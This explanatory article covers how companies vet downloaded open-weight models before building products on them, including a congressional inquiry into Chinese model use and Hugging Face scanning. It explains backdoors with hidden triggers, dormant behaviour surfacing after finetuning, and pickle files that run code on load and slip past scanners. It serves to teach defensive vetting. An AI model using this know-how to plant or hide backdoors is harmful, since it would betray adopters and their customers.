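# How organizations vet externally sourced base models before building products on them

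## What an organization takes on when it downloads a model

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Its publisher, the organization that trained it, releases the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, but usually keeps the training data private. An organization that builds a product on the model is an adopter. Many companies now do this instead of training their own models, and they often finetune the model first, which means training it further on their own data. The base model is whatever trained model the adopter starts from.

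An organization vets a model to try to find out what it is getting before its product depends on it. It did not watch the training, seldom sees the data, and cannot count on the publisher to repair a mistake later. A company that serves a model from its own computers can patch or withdraw it, but nobody can roll back an open-weight release, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was then being downloaded more than three million times a month, as its example of a release that the publisher could not reverse.

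### From publisher to product

Brackwell, an invented company, sells kitchen appliances online. It wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about deliveries and returns, looks up their orders, and issues refunds of up to $100 without staff approval. It has 60,000 old support conversations to train on, but far too little money to train a model from scratch.

The model Brackwell will use comes from a publisher that trains it in two rounds. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the actual next token more probable. In the second, the publisher usually finetunes the model on text laid out as conversations, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, uses "base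 model" only for the model produced by the first round. An adopter can start from either the base model or the finetuned one, and most of the checks are the same.

The publisher then uploads the model to a model hub, a website that hosts models for download. Hugging Face is the largest. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted about 2.1 million models there. Each model is stored in a repository, a folder with a dated history of every change. It normally comes with a model card, in which the publisher describes the model's origin, intended use, test scores and limitations.

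A model may pass through other parties between its first publisher and Brackwell. Anyone can download a model, finetune it or shrink it, and upload the result under a new name. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often go through many such stages, in several jurisdictions, which gives more people the chance to introduce something harmful and makes it harder to determine who is responsible for it. A model's provenance is the record of who made it, from what, and what anyone has done to it since. Its lineage is the part of that record that lists the earlier models it descends from. Some organizations also keep an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that went into a system.

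A model's problems can carry over to the models and applications built on it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced a small sentiment-analysis model with about 655,000 downloads that a security scanner had flagged for its unsafe file format. They found 24 models finetuned from it, some with the same unsafe format, and 82 applications running it on Hugging Face's servers.

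Brackwell's engineers download their model with a line or two of code. They finetune it on the old conversations, which either changes its weights or adds a small set of new ones beside them. To deploy it, they write its standing instructions, connect it to the order database and the refund system, and put it on the website. Customers see it as Brackwell's assistant and will blame Brackwell for its mistakes.

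### What the download contains

A typical repository holds a readme (usually the model card), some small settings files, several very large weight files and occasionally program code, according to *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026).

The main settings file, called the configuration, gives the model's dimensions, such as how many layers it has and how many tokens are in its vocabulary. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the loading software reads the configuration, builds a model of that shape filled with random numbers, and then replaces those numbers with the publisher's weights. The shape is called the architecture, and a particular set of weights for it is called a checkpoint. The guide's example checkpoint is about 29 gigabytes, split over six files, with an index that lists which file contains each named block of numbers.

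The file format of a model's weights affects security. The older format, pickle, stores a list of instructions that the computer follows to rebuild the saved data, and those instructions can run any program. A newer format, safetensors, stores a short header followed by plain numbers. Loading a safetensors file cannot run code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*.

The tokenizer and the chat template are two of the smaller parts that are easy to overlook. The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each a number, since the model works only with numbers. The chat template formats a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with markers for who is speaking. Different publishers use different markers, even for models finetuned from the same original, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes a model drastically worse. Brackwell needs the template to format its training conversations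 and, later, its live ones. If the two formats do not match, the finished assistant may perform badly for a reason unrelated to its weights.

Some models also ship with their own code. A configuration can describe a standard architecture, but a publisher that has invented a new kind of layer has to supply the program that computes it. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74 percent. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open-weight models of 2025. The adopter has to turn on a setting to allow such code, which then runs with the same permissions as any other program the engineer starts.

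### Why weights do not read like source code

If Brackwell were buying an ordinary refund program, a reviewer could open the source code, find the lines that approve a refund, and work out every condition under which they run. Any secret exception a programmer had added would be in the code, though it might be well disguised.

The code for a downloaded model, whether custom or standard, specifies only the arithmetic, which is the same for every checkpoint of one architecture, sound or faulty. Checkpoints differ in their weights, the numbers used in that arithmetic. Labels on the weights show where each block of numbers belongs in the structure, but not what it does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, borrows a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah to describe such systems as "grown more than they are built", meaning that developers set the conditions for training but do not design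 the mechanism that results.

Interpretability researchers try to work out how models work inside, and they disagree about how far they can get. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed at a full account. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described a turn toward work likely to help with safety within about six to eighteen months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year before, away from what it called ambitious reverse-engineering, and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons (the network's smallest working units) in models with up to trillions of weights, and that the field gave up on them too early because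 of faults in old architectures and weak tools.

Some practical evidence supports the optimists. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that looking at neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. But their approach compares each neuron with the same neuron before finetuning, and an adopter often doesn't have the earlier model. Even with a correct description of every neuron, Brackwell's reviewer would still find it hard to tell whether any customer message could lead the assistant to approve a refund it should refuse. A reviewer can sometimes settle that kind of question by reading source code, but weights currently provide only clues.

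### Five things that can be wrong

**The file carries malicious code.** The harm happens when the engineer loads the model, before anyone has asked it a question. The code might steal passwords from Brackwell's network while the model itself answers perfectly, so testing its answers doesn't help. An adopter can instead check the file format, review any custom code as it would other source code, and run a file scan, which searches the model's files for code that could run on the adopter's computers. Choosing safetensors removes the danger only from the weights file, so any Python files that come with it need a separate check.

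**The downloaded file may not be the model it is labeled as.** Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways an attacker can cause this. The attacker can upload an altered copy of a good model and present it as an improved version, take over a respected publisher's account and replace the files there, or change the files on their way to the adopter, including in a stored local copy. Siddiq and colleagues discuss altered code, but the same methods would also work for altered weights.

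An organization can check a downloaded model against a hash or a digital signature. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A digital signature ties that fingerprint to a secret key that only the publisher should hold, so a user can verify that nobody has tampered with the file "en route", as *Sentry* (2025) puts it. A signature is stronger evidence because an intruder who controls the publisher's page can replace both the file and the hash listed there. A mismatched hash doesn't necessarily mean an attack. *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on tampering with shared models, reports that the page for one public image model had listed two different hashes over time, neither of which matched the file available for download. The paper suggests that the owner may have updated the model and forgotten to change the hash.

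**The publisher's training left a flaw by accident.** For example, the training text may have included little about consumer law, so the model confidently makes up return periods. Hashes and file scans won't reveal this flaw, because the file is genuine. The model card and the bill of materials may reveal it if the publisher wrote them candidly and completely, but Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit basics such as how much data the publisher filtered. The adopter mostly has to rely on its own tests, which can include asking the model questions like those its customers ask and red-teaming, which means trying to make the model misbehave.

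A **backdoor** is behaviour planted in a model that stays hidden until a particular condition, the trigger, is met. Brackwell's assistant might handle refunds correctly for everyone except customers who include a certain odd phrase. Realistic testing tends to reveal accidental flaws eventually, but whoever plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. Red-teaming can still help, but a clean result is weaker evidence against a backdoor than against an accidental flaw. Provenance matters more here because it narrows down who had the opportunity to plant one. A weight scan can also examine the weights or the model's internal activity for signs of a planted behaviour. *BadNets* called for research into this kind of detection and expected it to be difficult because a trained network's behaviour is hard to explain.

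**The model is sound as downloaded and changes when finetuned.** Dormant behaviour is absent from the downloaded model but appears once the adopter finetunes it, whether or not anyone intended it. It can arise without an attacker, since finetuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Accurate tests of the download can still miss it, because Brackwell's customers will only use the finetuned version. The UK AI Security Institute notes that testing a model's inputs and outputs does not let an auditor assess the risks of later modifications. A trial finetune provides more direct evidence. The adopter finetunes a candidate before approving it, solely to test the result. To help interpret that result, the adopter can finetune and test a reference model, which is a second model from an unrelated publisher, in the same way. If both models start to mishandle refunds, Brackwell should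 check its own data first.

These faults can occur together. Someone may hijack a publisher's account to distribute a backdoor, and a planted behaviour may stay dormant until finetuning. They are still worth distinguishing because a check that is excellent for one can be worthless for another.

### The right file and the right behaviour

The easiest checks to automate confirm a file's identity, meaning that its bytes are the ones the publisher released. They don't show how the model will behave, which is what a business cares about. Hugging Face tells users in *Pickle Scanning* that a signed upload guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. If the publisher trained a flaw into the model, by accident or on purpose, the file Brackwell downloads will contain that flaw even if its signature is valid.

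Conversely, good behaviour in tests does not show that the file is genuine, since a copy with a backdoor may answer every test question as the original would. Brackwell needs evidence both that the file is genuine and that it behaves well. It also needs to record exactly which version each test used, because a repository's contents can change under the same name. For this reason, Hugging Face advises anyone who loads custom code to request a specific revision.

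Once Brackwell finetunes the model, the publisher's signature no longer matches the weights. The new file must be measured and signed again, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes. Brackwell can do this in minutes with its own key, but it has no equally quick way to renew what it knew about the model's behaviour.

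## How companies choose and approve models in practice

Much of the public evidence on how large companies choose open-weight models comes from a congressional investigation. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report on American businesses that use Chinese models. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want American businesses to rely less on Chinese models and picked the three companies as illustrations, so the cases are evidence about those companies but not about how common their practices are.

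### What Airbnb and DoorDash told Congress

Airbnb uses customized versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer support. It runs them on service providers' servers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the committees' findings. One Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another model, which Airbnb finetuned, summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Brackwell, the invented appliance seller, wants to do something similar on a much smaller scale.

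Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company preferred Qwen in some situations because it was "fast and cheap". In May 2026, Lung reported in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models* that Airbnb was also using American open models and that its support agent could handle 70 percent of customer service tickets.

DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had either downloaded or tested models made by six or more Chinese developers. It counted 25 Chinese model families that it had authorized and put to "non-trivial" use, a label it applied where computing and serving had cost $5,000 or more. This threshold is a poor guide to risk, because a small model that reads customers' addresses might cost less than $5,000 to run, while a harmless one that sorts millions of menu photos might cost far more.

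DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately in most other uses. This difference is plausible because a team that has built other software around a model's behavior has to rebuild and retest that software too.

*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. The committees pointed out that spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use these models. A company's own purchasing department can miss them too, because it normally learns of a new supplier when somebody has to approve a contract or pay an invoice, and an engineer can download a free model without either.

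The committees also asked how the companies had vetted their models. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee asked whether the company had evaluated the security of the weights before deployment. They asked whether anyone had independently audited the weights for backdoors or hidden ways of sending data out and, if not, whether Airbnb had internally discussed the decision not to audit them.

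In July, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner sent DoorDash more precise questions. They requested any tests for tampering, behaviour that depends on a trigger, insecure code and misuse of tools. For each kind of test DoorDash had not run, they asked whether the test did not apply, or whether the company had relied on someone else's testing, accepted the risk or dealt with the risk in another way. Any adopter could use these four answers in its own records.

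All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The accounts by Bot Mutiny, IANS and Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, cover what the models do, where they run or how quickly a company could replace them. None describes Airbnb or DoorDash inspecting a model's weights, so it is unclear whether either did. DoorDash said it had "authorized" 25 model families, which implies some approval step but doesn't show what that step involved.

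DoorDash has published results from DashBench, a benchmark it built for AI systems that review code. It scored each system on 105 cases by weighted recall, the share of real faults caught, with a critical fault counting eight times as much as a minor one. Some of the systems pair a "scout" model with a "reviewer" model. The pair DoorDash was then using, both Claude models from the American company Anthropic, scored 53.6 percent. GPT 5.5 without a scout scored 30.7 percent. The highest-scoring system used Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as scout and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as reviewer.

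ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026) reports that co-founder Andy Fang described DoorDash's system as giving an open-weight model the easier part of a job and another model the harder part. His account is good evidence that DoorDash compared models on its own work instead of trusting a public leaderboard. However, a high score for finding faults in code provides no evidence about backdoors. The committees conducting the inquiry asked DoorDash separately for any security, reliability and legal considerations it had weighed.

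Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. He was giving an opinion about companies in general. The published facts about Airbnb and DoorDash show that cost mattered to them, but not that they ignored security.

### What developers report checking

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed many more people, though in less depth. The respondents were 50 producers, who had published at least one language model on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who had used a Hugging Face model in an application on GitHub. They could choose more than one way they verified the base model they worked with.

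| Way of verifying a base model | Consumers (95) | Producers (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Hub metadata, such as tags and model cards | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Academic publications | 34.7% | 56.0% |
| Reputation of the organization | 24.2% | 48.0% |
| Manual audit or weight inspection | 14.7% | 24.0% |

The last row represents only 14 consumers. It also combines two very different activities, so it doesn't show how many looked at the weights. Someone who read the settings files by hand might reasonably have chosen that answer.

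The more popular checks are less independent of one another than they look, because the publisher writes the model card and often the paper too. A consumer who finds that the two agree may only have confirmed that the publisher is consistent.

Ajibode and colleagues also asked respondents to pick their three main concerns from a list of eleven. Among consumers, 18.9 percent chose security vulnerabilities in a model's weights or code. More chose performance that doesn't match the publisher's claims (42.1 percent), incomplete or unclear documentation (31.6 percent) and licence violations (23.2 percent). With only three choices, a developer could worry about security and still leave it out. Still, the ranking fits how consumers select models. They most often rated a model's size, documentation and licence as critical. Only 12.5 percent rated a known organization as critical, and 8.3 percent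 rated "likes" and other signs of popularity that way.

When documentation is missing, consumers search other sites, ask other users, run small tests or move on to a different model. One said that if the uncertainty remained, they would avoid using the model for anything like production, or treat it only as an experimental baseline. This policy is sensible and easy to follow because so many models are available, but it works less well when only one or two are good enough for the job.

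The survey had low response rates, with 95 consumers replying to 1,838 invitations (about 5 percent) and 50 producers replying to 697 (about 7 percent). The researchers could invite only people with a public email address, and those willing to spend 15 to 20 minutes on questions about documentation and lineage may care more about those subjects than most. If so, the figures overstate how much checking goes on.

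The other limit is that the consumers were individual developers found through their code on GitHub, not corporate buyers. A company's security or legal department might do checks that its engineers never see, so the results are better evidence about the person at Brackwell who proposes a model than about the people who approve it.

Some of these complaints are several years old. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), which also looked at Hugging Face, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners. The main difficulties they identified were missing information, gaps between claimed and actual performance, and risks in the models themselves. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common a problem is, but the first two are also the top two concerns of the consumers in the 2026 survey.

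### An approval from request to re-review

A written policy is more concrete than general advice, but it records what an organization wants its staff to do, and they may do less. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* is a checklist for assessing a model before anyone uses it with university data or connects it to internal systems. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, covers the legal side, but it is advice to clients and not evidence of what they do. The process below combines these two documents with the records that the committees requested from DoorDash, and applies them to Brackwell.

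The process starts when an engineer at Brackwell submits a request that names the model, its publisher, the exact version and where it will come from, and describes the job. The description must include what the model will be able to see and do, in this case read the order database and issue refunds of up to $100. The same model could be low risk when used to draft product descriptions and much higher risk when given access to money. The committees asked DoorDash for a similar list that included models it had only evaluated, which a company could not supply if it started its records at deployment.

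Licence review can come next, since it takes little effort and may rule the model out. Cooley calls licensing the threshold issue. Open-source software usually comes with one of a few standard licences that lawyers know well, but publishers of open-weight models increasingly write their own. A licence may forbid certain uses, limit the volume of use, or require the adopter to display the publisher's name. Some licences prohibit using the model's answers to develop a competing model. Others require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms.

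Brackwell's lawyer needs to check that the licence allows finetuning and use in a commercial, customer-facing product. The lawyer should also ask what Brackwell might do later. For example, if it wants to save money by training a smaller model on the assistant's answers, a clause about competing models might prevent that, depending on its wording. Growth can matter too, because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

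If another party modified the model before Brackwell found it, Cooley advises checking the earlier licences too. The firm also warns that adopters who run a model themselves may have no indemnity, a promise by the publisher to cover their losses if someone sues. Courts have not settled how copyright applies to training data, so even a careful reading of the licence leaves some legal risk.

For the security review, Oxford tells staff to confirm that the publisher is a real organization or person with a traceable history. Staff should download only from the original source, compare the file's hash with the published one, prefer the safetensors format and scan every file before loading it. The checklist also covers the software around the model, including example notebooks, which they should not assume are safe.

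The first run is in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can't reach anything valuable. Oxford's sandbox has no real passwords or sensitive data, and no connection to internal systems. These precautions would do little to reveal whether a refund assistant has learned the wrong rules.

To evaluate a model, Oxford requires a defined set of tests and does not accept informal experimentation. Its list includes prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model will read), invented facts, bias and leaks of sensitive data. Staff must also test kinds of misuse that fit the intended job. Brackwell, for example, might test how the model handles a customer who claims the same refund three times under slightly different names. Staff must save every prompt and result. The committees told DoorDash that a meaningful evaluation must go beyond benchmark scores and cost, and should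 consider the tools and permissions the model will have.

Oxford's checklist covers finetuning only as something the licence must permit. If Brackwell followed it and finetuned the model after approval, the approval would be based on tests of the model before finetuning. Brackwell could first approve the model only for finetuning, then require a second round of tests before launch.

Oxford then sets three questions for sign-off:

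- Can staff trace where the model came from and what it was trained on?
- Has it behaved acceptably in realistic tests, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave?
- Is there a named owner, a documented version and a review date on record?

A "no" to any of the checklist's questions pauses the process, and a "no" to the question about origin and training means that staff should not proceed. Read strictly, that rule would exclude most open-weight models, because their publishers usually keep the training data private. Elsewhere in the same checklist, staff need only consider whether undisclosed data creates a legal, ethical or bias risk. A company that copies this policy should decide which rule applies. Otherwise its reviewers will either reject nearly every model or get used to answering "yes" when they don't know.

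Approval can come with conditions. Oxford gives a model only the access it needs, particularly to tools that can change other systems or contact the internet, and sends the model's logs to a place it cannot reach. Brackwell's managers could approve the assistant to look up orders but have staff confirm its refunds for the first few months. This would limit the damage from faults, including any that testing had missed, but Brackwell would save less labour than it had hoped.

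In their request for a briefing, the committees asked to meet the DoorDash staff responsible for AI infrastructure, software security, model evaluation, procurement, and legal or compliance review. It is reasonable to include the same roles in the decision, though in a smaller company two or three people might cover them all. Having a named owner, as Oxford insists, matters more than the size of the group, because somebody has to receive the warning if the publisher announces a flaw.

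The company records the approved model in an inventory with its owner, permitted use, exact version, risk rating and next review date. ComplexDiscovery advises companies that decide not to test a model to document that decision as carefully as they would document tests. If someone discovers a problem in a base model, the company can use the inventory to find every product that depends on it. Free downloads leave no invoices, so the company may have no other list. Oxford also requires a rollback plan before launch, and DoorDash's six-month estimate suggests why a company should plan early how to replace a model.

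Organizations review an approved model again when something changes. Oxford forbids production systems from automatically loading the latest version, so a publisher's update cannot reach users until staff have assessed it. A model can still need another review when its files have not changed. The committees asked whether DoorDash reassesses models after a change in the developer's ownership, legal status or affiliations, and Cooley recommends contingency plans for new licence terms and regulations. Brackwell would also have reason to review its model each time it finetuned it on newer conversations.

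### Country of origin as an approval criterion

Oxford's checklist covers a publisher's credibility without regard to its country, which the House committees consider important in itself. A company that ruled out Chinese models would lose many strong candidates. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading open-model repository. In the latest ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

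In their April letter to Airbnb, the committees argued that Chinese models may censor or slant their answers because Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". They also argued that Chinese models are less safe, citing government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with far more malicious requests than American models did. Finally, they argued that when a company uses a model through a remote service, its customers' data may pass through firms that Chinese law requires to assist the state's intelligence work.

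Chesky responded to the argument about data by telling Lung that Airbnb was not a customer of any Chinese company and gave none of them data, and that the lawmakers were misunderstanding the technology. He was largely right about models that run on American servers. The letter raised this risk only for models accessed remotely, and IANS reports that the committees later accepted that American hosting makes it much less likely that users' data will go directly to China.

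ComplexDiscovery points out that local hosting does not by itself prove that no data leaves, because the software around the model may send data out or be misconfigured. Chesky also said that an open-source model "does not have access to data". That is true in the sense that its publisher can't see what users type, but an assistant must read customers' messages to answer them. If it can also contact outside websites, a planted behaviour could in principle send some of that information out. Brackwell can reduce this risk by blocking outside connections the assistant doesn't need, and should do so wherever the model comes from.

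Local hosting does not address the other two arguments, because a model's training is the same on any server. But the committees' evidence about Qwen did not fully support their conclusion. The jailbreaking tests they cited were of DeepSeek's model. They extended the findings to Qwen because Alibaba must follow the same Chinese content rules, and wrote that Qwen therefore introduced "identical structural vulnerabilities". A shared duty to censor is a good reason to test Qwen on political subjects, but it cannot establish how readily Qwen complies with malicious requests, which depends on how Alibaba trained it. ComplexDiscovery likewise notes that the government evaluation did not cover any of Moonshot's models.

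Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, also defended foreign models in May. He told an audience that an open-source model's origin should matter less if it has the right licence, because a community watches over such software and would notice a problem. This argument is stronger for software whose source code people can read. In an open-weight model, a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger might go unnoticed for a long time, even by a large community.

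The chairmen worded their July letter to DoorDash more carefully than the one to Airbnb. A White House official had accused Moonshot of distilling American companies' models, which means training its own model on their answers. Moonshot denied this through Chinese media, according to ComplexDiscovery. The chairmen wrote that even solid evidence of unauthorized distillation would not, on its own, establish that a model contained malicious code or compromised weights. They considered such evidence relevant to the developer's practices and to whether sanctions might interrupt the model's use.

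A model's origin helps an adopter judge who could have influenced the training and what legal trouble might follow, but it can't replace testing. Cooley similarly treats foreign origin as part of standard diligence "rather than as a bar to adoption". The firm recommends checking whether the developer is subject to export controls or other trade restrictions, and considering a further review when the work involves sensitive or government-related data.

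The committees have been somewhat inconsistent about how far they want companies to go. In their letter to DoorDash, they wrote that federal policy should "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models, but the press release, House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), quotes the same passage with the word "reduce". Their November recommendations would bar Chinese-developed models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, subject to a narrow waiver process, from federal systems and contract work. These proposals to the government do not bind a private company that sells kitchen appliances.

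If Brackwell hoped to sell to federal agencies, it might still decide to avoid Chinese models in case the proposals became law. To apply that rule, it would need to know which model each candidate was built from, because an American publisher may have started from Qwen and released the result under a new name. Cursor's customers faced a similar problem. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only after an outside developer identified the original.

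## What a model hub's signals and file scans show

Ajibode and colleagues surveyed application developers and found that two in five used a hub's tags and model cards to verify a base model. Much of that information comes from the publisher, the party the adopter is trying to check. The rest of a model's page comes from users' clicks, the hub's software or outside scanning companies. Brackwell's engineer will see all of it side by side on Hugging Face.

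| Signal | Who supplies it | Who checks it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download count | The hub's servers | Nobody checks who is downloading | Requests for the model's files |
| Likes | Anyone with an account | Nobody | Attention |
| Verified organization | The hub | The hub | Who controls the account |
| Model card | The publisher | Readers, if they try | What the publisher is willing to state |
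| Stated base model | The publisher | Readers, if they compare the two models | A claim about lineage |
| Licence tag | The publisher | The adopter's lawyer | The terms the publisher says apply |
| Leaderboard score | The publisher or the leaderboard's operator | Anyone who reruns the test | Performance on that test |
| Scan badge | The hub and scanning companies | Researchers, occasionally | No match with what the scanner looks for |

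A listing does not mean that anyone at the hub has approved the model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that somebody had removed their safeguards, and questioned how well the company was following its own content policy.

### Popularity, names and descriptions

Hugging Face counts a download whenever its servers receive a request for certain files, usually the small configuration file, according to its *Models Download Stats*. A request for information about the file also counts, although it transfers no weights. Hugging Face counts repeat requests from the same user separately, so one test server that checks for a model every hour can add about 720 downloads a month.

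A high download count is some evidence that a model works, since people rarely keep using one that doesn't. But the University of Oxford tells staff not to treat it as evidence of safety. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that a malicious 2026 upload posing as a version of MiniLM, a small language model, had 126 downloads within an hour. Few unknown models attract that many human users so quickly, so automated requests probably made up much of the total. Likes are no better as a safety check, because they require only a click.

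A verified-organization badge is more useful, because an imitator can copy a company's logo and description but should not be able to get its badge. However, the badge would remain if an intruder took over the account, and many honest publishers don't have one. Oxford also tells staff to compare the account with the organization's own website and look through its earlier models.

An account name alone is weaker evidence. If its owner gives it up and the hub lets someone else register it, an adopter's old download code could fetch the new owner's files. Code that requests an exact revision should fail instead, which is another reason for Brackwell to record the revision it approved.

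The model card is the fullest description on the page, but users often find it inadequate. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted 662 discussion threads about 38 popular Hugging Face models by topic. Seventy-two were about the quality of documentation and example code, and twelve were about benchmarks. Some users could not reproduce the published scores. These counts reflect what people chose to discuss, so they don't measure what share of model cards is incomplete. The sample also excluded models with fewer than 50 threads, and obscure models could easily have worse documentation.

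Testers can fail to reproduce a score for innocent reasons, such as using a different prompt or chat template. Even a reproducible score may have little to do with how well a model handles refunds, so Brackwell should use leaderboards to shortlist models and then run its own tests.

The licence tag is a short label, so Brackwell's lawyer needs to read the licence itself. Liu and colleagues counted 137 threads on access and licensing, more than on documentation. Many were about trouble getting access to models, particularly Meta's Llama family, so the count is poor evidence of how often licence tags are wrong.

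The publisher also fills in the name of the base model, and may leave it out or get it wrong. Several malicious uploads in 2026 used the names of Llama or Qwen models they had no real connection to. An adopter can test whether a model descends from the claimed base by comparing the two models' weights.

### Why loading a file can run a program

Hugging Face explains that the danger in a pickle file comes mainly from two kinds of instruction. One fetches a named function from the Python software on the computer, and the other calls that function with values from the file. A legitimate file might call a function that arranges numbers into a table of the right shape, while a malicious one can call a function that runs operating-system commands. The loading software treats both calls alike, and the command may have finished before the engineer gives the model any input.

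The safetensors format has no instruction for calling a function. According to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), a file's header lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the loader rejects any file that those blocks do not fill exactly, which leaves no room for extra data at the end.

Some other formats store a written description of the model instead of a list of instructions, but they can be less safe than they look. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools that use such descriptions. Each flaw allowed a file to run code on the user's computer. The developers have since fixed all six, but a format that can describe any model may also be able to describe a harmful program, a risk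 Safetensors avoids by storing much less.

The name of Keras's "safe mode" setting seems to reassure people. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and found that 44 worried that a model might run unwanted code with the setting off, but only eight worried with it on. Google's security team told the researchers that it did not consider the setting reliable enough to be a security boundary.

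Pickle remains common even among new models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories that had more than 1,000 monthly downloads and were created in the year to June 2026. It found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3 percent), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A rule against pickle would therefore make Brackwell reject some respectable candidates, though not many.

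An adopter that needs a pickle file can use a restricted loader, which permits only functions on an approved list. But harmless models sometimes need functions that are not on the list. In a comparison by Ali and Case, PickleBall, a research tool of this kind, blocked all 84 malicious files but also rejected 51 of 252 harmless ones.

### What the scanners look for

A typical scanner reads a pickle file without executing it. It identifies the functions the file would import and checks them against lists of dangerous or approved ones. Hugging Face displays these functions next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious.

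A scanner that checks only a function's name cannot distinguish harmless uses from harmful ones. For example, many image-recognition models in the YOLO family use a general Python function that looks up part of an object. Qin and colleagues found that these models use it for ordinary model rebuilding, but an attacker could use it as a step toward something harmful.

Hugging Face scans every file each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. It runs ClamAV, a general antivirus program that does not cover pickle attacks, and PickleScan, which it built with Microsoft, according to JFrog. Two security companies provide further scans. Protect AI's Guardian covers pickle, Keras and other file types. JFrog's scanner examines any code it finds for signs of malicious use, because code in a weights file is not always malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party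 scanner*. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its results would also appear on the hub's file pages.

The hub then gives the file the most severe label that any scanner assigned. Digregorio and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2025 by uploading 11 files, some harmless and some malicious, with the company's permission. Combining the scanners caught one malicious file that only Protect AI recognized, but it also caused harmless models to be marked "Unsafe" when a single scanner raised a false alarm. The hub labeled two malicious files "Safe" even though none of the scanners supported their format. The researchers recommended clearer labels, and "not scanned" would be more useful to readers in such cases.

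A missing badge does not mean that a file passed its scan either, since the scan may still be pending or may have failed, according to Hugging Face. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle files without a valid scan result, though they inspected the files and saw nothing malicious.

When a scan flags a file, the hub warns users but generally lets them decide whether to trust it (*SafePickle*, 2026). Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the warning as a small tag beside the file and argues that users have little protection. An engineer who downloads a model with a line of code may never open the page where the tag appears. Brackwell would do better to run its own scan automatically and stop the download if the scan fails or finds a problem.

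### How often the scanners are wrong

JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that the hub's danger labels can both flag harmless files and miss malicious ones. JFrog sells a model scanner and has an interest in criticizing simpler ones, but independent measurements support the warning. Qin and colleagues collected 8,859 pickle files with valid Hugging Face results, of which 5,840 were labeled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They examined all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them harmless.

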